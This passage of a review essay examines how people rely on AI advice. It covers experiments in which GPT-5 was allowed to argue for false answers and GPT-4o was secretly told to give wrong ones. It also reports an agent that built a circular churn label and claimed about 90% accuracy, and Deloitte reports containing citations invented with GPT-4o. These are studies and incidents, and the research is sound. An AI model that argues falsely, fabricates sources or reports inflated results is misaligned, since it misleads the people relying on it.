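The only other clue was the quality of the arguments, and people noticed it. Without feedback, people who disagreed with the adviser in the first four conversations of the third experiment switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. But this scepticism did not carry over to the fifth question. In the second experiment, people whose adviser had always been right also estimated afterwards that it had made fewer errors, yet they had followed it no more often. Readers seem able to reject a false claim without concluding that its source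 is unreliable.

Feedback also made a difference for some participants in the third experiment who had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. With feedback, they followed hints from a good source 25% of the time and from a bad one 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People therefore seem to learn whether an adviser's answers are worth following, and they may not need a conversation to do so.

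The balanced design probably makes readers look more helpless than they would be in a field they know. If a manager is right about 80% of the things she feels sure of, an always-right adviser will agree with her on about 80% of those questions, and an always-wrong one on about 20%. She could notice that difference without being told the correct answers. The participants lacked this advantage because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

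Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or ambiguous. If the national discount scheme goes ahead and retention falls, the cause could be the scheme, a competitor's sale or a bad winter, so the manager may never find out whether the original report was wrong.

These experiments also differ from ordinary use. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for being right. Their adviser always disagreed with them on the question that counted, and the researchers had allowed it to lie. A model that makes honest mistakes might be less persuasive, or more persuasive if its arguments are not obviously strained.

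### The comparison with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants received advice from another participant instead of GPT-5. Across all five conversations, people finished with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the participant and adviser agreed from the start. A good record also increased how often people followed the AI much more than it did for human advisers. On the fifth question, people followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% of the time if it had been right on half the earlier questions. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be chance.

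Jones and colleagues describe this as trusting LLMs more than people, but much of the gap could come from GPT-5's better arguments. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and they had to defend an assigned answer, which in 48% of conversations was not the one they had originally given. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long and used mathematics in 59% of conversations, against 13% for the humans. Even when defending a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The comparison is weak evidence of how the manager would weigh a model's report against one from an experienced analyst.

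### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Advice can also change whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask an AI for help. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

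In three of the experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
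| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice, people almost never answered "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for the advice. They gave wrong answers instead. Among unpaid participants in Study 3, wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%, partly because people also gave fewer right ones. Some must have abandoned answers that they knew or could have worked out.

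They were also much more confident. In Study 2, the only one to measure confidence, unpaid participants averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The first figure includes people who said they didn't know, but even if all of them had reported zero, the rest would have averaged only about 36.

Payment helped a little. Paid participants asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and gave more right answers when they had AI. The researchers did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, so the gain may not come entirely from their own judgement. Reminders of the payment before every question, introduced in Study 3, also brought back some "I don't know" answers. Even so, under the payment rule, paid participants with AI in that study would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without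 AI.

The researchers deliberately chose questions about film details that Step 3.5 Flash, the model giving the advice, got wrong almost every time. This rules out the explanation that people stopped saying "I don't know" because the AI had given them the right answers.

The study does not show that participants were unreasonable, because nobody had told them that the questions were chosen from ones the AI gets wrong. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone whose usual chatbot is right most of the time could sensibly expect that here, and newer models did often answer most of the same questions correctly. Because of how the questions were chosen, the study also cannot estimate how often AI misleads people in everyday life, which was not its aim. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the number of "I don't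 know" answers falls as much when the advice is usually right. If it does, most of the fall would be an improvement.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the accuracy of advice from one question to the next, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In an invented example, a coat and a scarf cost £110 together, and the coat costs £100 more than the scarf. Most people first think the scarf costs £10, but it costs £5.

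Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, always with a short explanation. In the first study, 238 people had access to GPT-4o and 121 worked alone. The first group consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

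| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

(The last two columns include puzzles on which people chose not to consult the assistant.)

The wrong advice did less harm than the 79.8% follow rate suggests. In Study 1, people consulted the assistant on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles. Their accuracy was only 14 points lower than that of people working alone, so in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they followed wrong advice, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway, often by falling for the same tempting answer.

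Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their accuracy figures are good evidence that people adopt the output but weaker evidence that they barely scrutinize it, because someone who reads an explanation carefully and misses the flaw gives the same answer as someone who never read it.

In Study 1, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Assuming right and wrong advice were equally common, their accuracy rose only from about 46% to 51%, so their overconfidence grew from roughly 20 points to 26. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong advice.

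The second study gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure lowered accuracy, but people who often used the assistant still solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right, and only 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the assistant, people under the same pressure solved 32.6%.

In the third study, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were more selective as well as more sceptical. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the study can't separate the two effects. When the advice was wrong, these participants still scored 19 points lower than they did without AI, compared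 with 12 points lower for the others. The scores without AI come from one puzzle per person, so the larger drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the money and feedback made the drop smaller.

### Checking in real conversations

Laboratory participants may be unusually passive because nothing in their lives depends on a film or a puzzle. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined everyday exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. In 28.7% of them, the user visibly questioned the answer by asking for support ("What is your source?") or disputing it.

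A small share of conversations had much higher rates. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 71% or more of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help than in writing, perhaps because faulty code produces an error message, unlike a faulty essay. This explanation would fit Jones and colleagues' finding about feedback, but it can't be confirmed from the logs.

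When the model expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to acceptance was only about 10% higher. The hedges may not have caused this difference, since the people who received them may have been asking different questions.

The 28.7% could underestimate checking, because a user who opens a textbook or asks a colleague leaves no trace in the chat. It could also overestimate checking, because it leaves out users who took the answer and left, and it counts "Are you sure?" as a check even though the same model answers it. An AI model sorted the replies into accepted and questioned, and the researchers did not measure how many cases it missed. The figure also excludes readers like the manager at head office if a colleague ran the analysis and forwarded her the report.

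### When always following is the best policy

A high over-reliance rate can be the result of a sensible choice. Suppose a reader answers two-option questions and is right 60% of the time on her own. Her adviser is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and she cannot check anything. Over 100 questions, the possible policies compare like this:

| Policy | Final answers right | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
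|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the adviser | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| When they disagree, follow half the time at random | 75 | 70% | 20% |
| Always keep her own answer | 60 | 40% | 40% |

The best policy has the worst possible over-reliance rate, because the reader accepts all ten of the adviser's errors. Anyone who tried to minimise that rate would push her towards getting 40 questions wrong instead of 10. (The last row is 40% and not zero because she makes four of the same errors herself.)

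Disagreement does not tell her to hold out either. If $a$ is the adviser's accuracy and $r$ is hers, the chance that the adviser is right when they disagree is

$$P(\text{adviser right}\mid\text{disagree})=\frac{a(1-r)}{a(1-r)+(1-a)r}=\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.06}\approx 0.86$$

This is above one half whenever $a$ is greater than $r$. The same rule applies to a single question if $r$ is her chance of being right on that question, so she should keep an answer that she knows is 95% likely to be right. Jones and colleagues' participants averaged 95% confidence on the fifth question of the third experiment, but nearly half of their very confident answers across the experiments were wrong, so following a trusted adviser was not obviously foolish even on that question.

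The argument also covers people who follow an adviser they have seen fail. Suppose someone starts out trusting an adviser as much as if she had seen it get nine out of ten answers right. After four straight errors, she would put its accuracy at nine out of 14, or 64%. If her own answers are close to guesses, she would still expect to do better by following it. That could account for the 61% who followed the always-wrong adviser in the first experiment, where they had little confidence in their own answers. They rated it as unreliable afterwards, at 2.5 out of seven on average, but they may have trusted their own guesses even less.

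Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", and their figures illustrate why. If their assistant was right on half the puzzles, someone who always followed it would have scored 50%. In Study 1, people scored about 46% alone and about 51% with the assistant available, so having it did not lower their average score.

The objection is a strong reason not to treat the over-reliance rate as a measure of foolishness, but it does less to weaken the experiments' causal findings. Shaw and Nave varied the advice at random, so the 40-point difference between right and wrong advice in Study 1 measures how much the assistant's errors affect final answers. A firm needs to know that whether or not its staff are behaving sensibly.

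In many tasks, readers can also check the output themselves. The puzzles took only a little arithmetic, and participants who received payment and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often as the others, without rejecting more of the right advice. The others could probably have avoided some of their errors, although the participants who received feedback had also learned from it that the assistant made mistakes.

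Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a check catches a share $q$ of errors, a wrong answer costs $L$ and the check costs $k$, it pays when

$$(1-a)\,q\,L > k$$

If an adviser is right 90% of the time and a check catches half its errors, the check is worth up to half a cent for a film question worth 10 cents, and up to £10,000 for a discount scheme that would lose £200,000 if the report were wrong. Participants who accepted an answer about a film may have judged the value of checking correctly, but the manager would be making an expensive mistake if she accepted the report unchecked.

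### Right answers that people reject

People also make mistakes by ignoring good advice. The clearest evidence comes from the one-line hints in Jones and colleagues' third experiment. One group received correct hints on all of the first four questions, with feedback confirming each one, so anyone who rejected a hint kept a wrong answer they could easily have corrected. When the first hint contradicted their own answer, people followed it 32% of the time. By the fourth question, after three confirmed hints, they still followed it only 28% of the time.

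When an equally reliable adviser could explain itself in conversation, people followed it 74% of the time on the first question and 90% on the fourth. Conversation made correct advice much easier to accept, but it also made false advice more persuasive than a hint did.

People reject right answers even from capable models. In the fourth experiment, when GPT-5 argued for the correct answer on the fifth question, 22% of people kept their wrong one. The students in Cohen and colleagues' study also rejected many right answers that came without an explanation. According to a 2006 review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people underuse human advice too, typically moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view when moving halfway would be more accurate.

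In the two-option example above, someone who always keeps her own answer avoids six of the adviser's errors but makes 36 that the adviser would have prevented. A warning that made the manager distrust every report equally could also cause her more errors than it prevented. To be useful, the warning would have to make her reject more of the wrong reports than the right ones. A later section applies this standard to training and interface changes.

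## Why shared expertise changes what the reader understands

To reject more of the wrong reports than the right ones, a reader has to be able to tell them apart, which usually takes knowledge of the field. The manager at head office knows a lot about discounts and little about statistics. An analyst may have the opposite strengths, so each would catch errors the other missed. Whether someone counts as an expert reader therefore depends on the piece of work.

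### Four things expertise supplies

Suppose the model's report on the 1,200 customers says "Discounts raised retention by 8 percentage points (p = 0.004)". Expertise could help a reader with that sentence in four ways:

| What expertise supplies | Reader who has it | Reader who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of technical terms | Takes p = 0.004 as the chance of a difference at least this large if discounts had no effect | Takes it as a 0.4% chance that discounts don't work |
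| A sense of which results are plausible | Remembers earlier discounts that moved retention by 2 or 3 points, and wonders about 8 | Has nothing to compare the 8 with |
| The means to check | Looks up how often each group bought before the spring | Rereads the report |
| Knowledge of what competent work would contain | Notices that the report never compares how loyal the two groups were beforehand | Sees a finished report |

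The manager's experience gives her a sense of what is plausible, and the analyst has the rest of the relevant expertise. Some of what the manager lacks is easy to make up for. She can look up p-values in a textbook, and the students who answered law-school questions in Cohen and colleagues' study could check an explanation against the question in front of them. Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to look up. A sense of what is plausible can also lead an experienced reader to dismiss a result that is surprising but true.

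The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "common ground" for the knowledge that people in a conversation know they share, which lets them leave things out. An analyst writing for another analyst needn't spell out that a comparison of existing customers can't establish cause, because the colleague will supply that warning herself. If the colleague forwards the text to a manager, the manager gets no warning. This difference may partly explain why psychologists and biomedical researchers read research conclusions more narrowly than laypeople do. A model often has no information about who will read its report, so it can't determine what is safe to leave out.

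Common ground mostly concerns terms and the standards of competent work. The idea of "epistemic dependence", associated with the philosopher John Hardwig, is more relevant to whether readers have the means to check the work. He argued that a layperson can have good reason to believe an expert without having the expert's evidence or being able to assess it. Most of what anyone knows about medicine or engineering comes this way, which is reasonable. But the layperson still needs good reason to think the expert did the work properly, and a model's fluent prose doesn't provide one.

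People who can't assess the work itself have to rely on what they can see around it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people imagine they were patients and watch a technician scan for a blood clot. Participants reasonably rated the technician lower after a visible mistake, even though the scan always succeeded in the end. They also rated the technician's expertise higher when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked the AI for help, though automatic monitoring is little evidence of a technician's skill.

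### What "I see nothing wrong" is worth

The value of a clean reading depends on how many errors the reader would have caught. Suppose a model's output is right 70% of the time. An expert spots 60% of the errors and a novice spots 15%, and neither ever rejects right output. For a model with accuracy $a$ and a reader who detects a share $d$ of errors,

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{no fault found})=\frac{a}{a+(1-a)(1-d)}$$

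Over 1,000 outputs, the invented figures give:

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no fault found | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong, fault found | 180 | 45 |
| Wrong, no fault found | 120 | 255 |
| Share right when no fault found | 700/820 = 85% | 700/955 = 73% |

Finding no fault should raise the expert's confidence from 70% to 85%, but the novice's only to 73%. A novice who finds no fault and becomes as confident as the expert is overconfident by 12 points.

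That can be enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a discount scheme earns £50,000 if the report behind it is right and loses £200,000 if it is wrong. The scheme is worth running only if the report is more than 80% likely to be right. At the expert's figure of 85%, it earns about £13,000 on average. A novice who used that figure would expect the same profit but lose about £17,000 on average.

Novices also raise false alarms, which the calculation left out. If the novice objected to 15% of the right outputs as well as 15% of the wrong ones, finding no fault would give her no evidence about whether an output was right, and the probability would stay at 70%.

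The gap between the two readers narrows as models improve. If a model is right 90% of the time, its work is 96% likely to be correct when the expert finds no errors and 91% likely when the novice finds none, so a novice who adopts the expert's confidence is overconfident by only about 4 points. This assumes that the expert still catches 60% of the errors. If a better model's remaining mistakes are subtler, she could catch a smaller share, and finding no errors would be weaker evidence of correctness than she was used to.

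### Business users reading data analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, put people in much the same position as the retail manager. They recruited ten marketing, sales and business-development professionals who used data at work but had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical television company. A Llama 3.1 model had written and run the code for the analyses, then described its methods and results in ordinary language. Virk and Liu corrected any descriptions that didn't match the code, and participants saw only the descriptions.

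The study gave participants good reason to be suspicious. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, no flaw was caught by everyone, and some that could have led to a bad decision went unnoticed by all ten participants.

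Spotting several of the flaws took no technical knowledge. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000. Anyone could see the problem by comparing the question with the answer, but only five of the ten participants did. In another task, the AI treated views of a competitor's online adverts as something the company could adjust to increase its own sales. In a task about explaining sudden peaks in sales, the AI ignored holidays. Most participants missed this too, though people in marketing know that holidays affect sales.

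Virk and Liu conclude that the difficulty lay in applying familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting. One of the analyses shows how this can happen. In it, the AI compared two methods of predicting sales and called one better because its mean squared error was lower, at about 133,936,095. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. A reader who knows this can take the square root, which gives a typical error of about 11,600 in whatever units the sales are in. The natural next step is to compare that with a normal week's sales, or with the error from guessing the average every week. The AI made neither comparison, so its "better" method could still have been useless. A marketing associate who read the analysis saw no "obvious deficiencies" and described the test as using two different kinds of datasets, when the AI had split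 a single dataset into a part for fitting and a part for testing.

Participants overlooked omissions more often than explicit mistakes. Nobody named the variables the AI should have added when preparing data to predict sales. This fits the idea that people need to know what competent work contains to notice what is missing, and these participants had little chance to learn that.

Some of what the researchers counted as flaws is debatable. None of the ten participants objected when the AI looked for the best advertising budget only within the range the company had spent before. Virk and Liu think the AI should have considered the obvious option of spending more than ever before. A statistician might defend the AI's choice, because predictions are unreliable outside the range of the data.

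In a second survey, 18 new participants read the analyses as numbered steps, and half of the participants also saw two alternatives for each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the analysis tested only one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. On four of the other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The alternatives were often too technical for participants to assess, and the samples are too small to show which format is better.

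The study also had no comparison group of data scientists, so although it is good evidence that intelligent, forewarned business users miss serious errors, it can't show how many a specialist would have caught.

### Lay readers and medical advice

A larger experiment tested whether laypeople make better decisions after reading a model's medical advice. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 laypeople in Germany a description of a real patient's symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the symptoms at home. They chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app.

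| Advice | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (299 people) | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada (301 people) | 53.2% | 64.5% |

ChatGPT's advice made no detectable difference, perhaps partly because it wasn't much better than the readers' own judgment. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that, on their own, LLMs got 57.8% to 76.0% of symptom assessments right and laypeople got 47.3% to 62.4%. These ranges overlap, so a typical reader had little to gain from a typical model's advice.

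Ada's results are evidence against any strong claim that readers need to share the expertise behind advice. Its users knew no more medicine than ChatGPT's, yet their decisions improved by 11 points. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (about 70%) in earlier work, so its users got roughly two-thirds of the improvement they would have had by always following it. Laypeople can benefit from good advice without being able to check it, but they can't easily tell whether the advice is good.

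The researchers also interviewed 24 people while they used one of the two systems. Some said they accepted a recommendation because it fitted what they already knew or had experienced. A physician also checks advice against her experience, but hers covers thousands of patients. A layperson who does this is mostly agreeing with advice that matches her first guess. Interviewees also found it overwhelming to get a lot of information at once.

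The trial dates from March 2024, and its participants saw a prepared reply instead of typing their own questions. This avoided a problem that may arise in ordinary use, when people leave out a symptom that a doctor would know to mention.

### Specialists who miss the error

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how well expertise protects specialists from accepting wrong output in their own field. The participants were 20 professionals at a large technology company, including data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. Each used the same AI agent and had 30 minutes to build a system that predicts which employees will leave. The task came from a real hiring test and had a trap. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions said so.

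On its own, the agent got around this by making up a definition of "left" from some of the columns and then predicting it from the same columns. In the retail case, an agent might count anyone with fewer than two autumn purchases as a lost customer, then use that same number of purchases to predict who is lost. Its predictions would be almost perfect but wouldn't help the manager work out who will leave next year. The agent in the study reported accuracy of about 90% or more, which alone should have made an experienced analyst suspicious.

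In the study by Ma and colleagues, nine novices and six experts built a model. Two of the experts, both data scientists, noticed the flaw, and none of the novices did. With so few people, that difference could be chance. The paper reports that 78% of novices and 67% of experts failed to realise that the error was there, which understates the difference between the groups. Those percentages count only the seven novices and four experts whose work contained the flaw. They leave out two novices who avoided it, apparently by luck, since no novice showed any awareness of the problem.

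The researchers also asked participants about the work they had just produced, such as which information their model used to make predictions. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. Ma and colleagues write that expertise "raised the ceiling on understanding, but not the floor". One experienced data scientist handed the whole job to three sub-agents and ran out of time to review their work, so his knowledge could not help him understand it.

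Understanding the work took time that people could have spent finishing it. Those who understood their work well had completed 30% of it on average, and those who didn't had completed 76%. A manager who judged the reports by how finished they looked would have preferred the ones from people who didn't understand their work well.

Participants then reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Most of the defects visible in the text were each caught by more than half of the participants. Almost nobody caught the defects that required comparing a claim with its evidence. For example, all 20 participants missed that the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is effectively zero, and then explained what a negative relationship would mean.

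People can also know a field well without knowing how models go wrong in it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes researchers testing a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. One researcher spotted an answer that failed to treat two states as mutually exclusive, which an outsider would probably have missed. But the experts overlooked invented citations, which an outsider could have found with a search engine. The paper suggests that they didn't know models commonly invent references and that checking each one would have taken too long. Specialists learn from experience which mistakes their colleagues make, and competent colleagues rarely invent references.

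### Physicians given wrong advice

Medicine has better measurements of how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

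| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI suggested the right rating for a mammogram, so a hospital that looked only at those cases might conclude that junior staff with AI were as good as senior ones. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. The AI didn't explain its ratings, so a language model that argues for its answer could have a larger or smaller effect.

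*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the closest test with a language model, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. These were free of errors for one group, but for the other the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

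| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If these averages cover all six cases and scores fell only on the three with errors, the reasoning score on those three fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger among those who read the bad advice.

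The trial is strong evidence that qualified doctors don't reliably catch a model's errors. But it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice would have, because both groups had access to ChatGPT. It also can't show whether the course helped, because all the physicians had taken it. (A later section covers what such teaching achieves.) Half the cases contained a planted error, which is probably a much higher rate than a physician would expect from a model she had found useful before.

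Experience still matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. It also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, as one would expect if expertise works partly by making answers easier to check.

### Specialists who reject good advice

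Experts can also do worse by trusting their own judgment too much. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through up to six cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

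The obvious explanation is that the physicians ignored a model that was better at diagnosis than they were. They may also have asked it worse questions than the researchers did and never seen the output that scored so well. Either way, their expertise was not enough for them to benefit from the model.

Later results are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on treating and managing patients but took longer. It also cites 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with a model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied widely between studies, and the risk of bias was substantial.

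An average can also hide how often people reject good advice and accept bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they saw a model's, over 736 pairs of answers. Physicians failed to switch to the right answer in 35.7% of cases where they had been wrong and the model was right, and they gave up the right answer in 35.4% of cases where they had been right and the model was wrong.

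The physicians also judged whether the sources cited with each answer supported it, and this was strongly related to what they did next:

| | No source judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |

When these doctors looked at the sources and decided that one supported the answer, they were much more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. A source can be genuine and relevant and still not fit the patient in question. The cause could also run the other way, because doctors already convinced by the answer may have been more inclined to call its sources supportive.

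### Feeling like an expert and being one

Many studies rely on participants' own reports to decide who counts as an "expert". Ma and colleagues sorted participants using a questionnaire about their experience and confidence. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) use the term for people with high perceived expertise and say that it doesn't imply qualifications. They argue that perceived expertise is the main reason people discount advice, because those who feel more capable are less willing to defer. They review research in which experienced radiologists ignored correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and professional forecasters lost accuracy by giving algorithms less weight than laypeople did.

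How expert a reader feels and how many errors she catches affect different things. Her feeling sets her confidence after a clean reading, and her detection rate determines what confidence is justified. With the detection rates from the earlier calculation, there are four possibilities:

| | Spots 60% of errors | Spots 15% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Believes she spots 60% | Feels 85% sure, and 85% is justified | Feels 85% sure, but 73% is justified |
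| Believes she spots 15% | Feels 73% sure, but 85% is justified | Feels 73% sure, and 73% is justified |

A novice who knows she is a novice will miss more errors in AI-generated work than an expert will, but she won't be surprised by how many she missed.

People don't seem to know very well which group they are in, as the self-ratings in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments suggested. Seven of Ma and colleagues' 12 novices overestimated beforehand how closely they would be involved in the agent's work, and none underestimated it. The experts were close to accurate on average. Doing the task taught people little about their own involvement, since only four of the 20 changed their rating afterwards.

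Feeling expert can also make people rely less on good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always appropriate, and never told them whether they had decided correctly. Participants who felt expert accepted less of the advice as the session went on. Some participants received no advice on a random selection of the decisions, and were told that the AI gave advice selectively. This made those who felt expert more willing to accept the advice they did get, but tended to make the others less willing. The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against one's own, and argue that withholding some advice reduces this effort only for people who already have a firm view.

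People who feel expert don't necessarily distrust AI. In Ma and colleagues' sample, people who rated their expertise higher were also more comfortable delegating to it (a correlation of 0.51), perhaps because they worked at a technology company and used such tools often. People who started out more trusting ended the session more confident in their results, but their results were no better than anyone else's.

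According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, people rely on a model most when its answer sounds confident and they are unsure themselves. This is sensible if the model is usually right on such topics, but these readers are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

### When the work passes to someone else

Often a specialist uses a model and passes the result to someone outside the field, who assumes the specialist has checked it. In 2025 the Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars, about US$290,000 (Newsday, 2025), for a report produced this way. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the report in July.

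Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes how the errors in Deloitte's report came out. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, saw that the report credited a book to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field, so he concluded at once that an AI had probably made it up. The report also cited other works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

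Looking up a book takes a minute and no legal training, so anyone at the department could have found the error. But Rudge knew the field, so he knew which references in the 237-page report to suspect. To a reader outside the field, an invented book by a real professor looks the same as a real one, and people who pay a consulting firm for a long report expect the firm to have checked every reference already.

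Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version removed the invented material and disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI system, which TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* identifies as GPT-4o. The first version had not disclosed this, so the department had no particular reason to look for invented sources, which are much more common in a model's work than in a lawyer's.

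Deloitte also wrote that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Rudge disagreed, arguing that the report rested on a "non-expert methodology". Deloitte could be right, because a recommendation can be sound even when a footnote is wrong. But a book that doesn't exist can't have supported the passages that cited it. An official without training in welfare law would find it hard to judge who was right, and would again have to depend on a specialist.

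The detection calculation illustrates how much a mistaken assumption about checking can inflate a reader's confidence. Suppose a novice finds no fault in a model's output and believes that an expert has also read it and found none. If the expert did read it, and the two would miss errors independently, she should be 87% confident in the output. If the expert never read it, she should be only 73% confident. She read just as carefully in both cases, and she couldn't tell from the text whether the expert had read it.

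A similar case followed in Canada within weeks. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte, in a report that cost the government just under $1.6 million, cited a paper attributed to Tomblin Murphy, a nursing academic at Dalhousie University. She said that the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. In both countries the report was public, and someone who knew the people it named happened to read it. A retailer's internal report on discounts may never have such a reader.

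## Training models to state how sure they are

An accurate estimate of how likely a report is to be right would help a manager who can't assess it and can't tell whether anyone else has. A model's token probabilities often contain the information needed for this estimate, since they can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Ordinary training does little to reward models for stating it, and several research groups have tried to change that.

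### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a base model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthday of a minor public figure, follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen them can't work them out. Under simplified assumptions, the researchers prove that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

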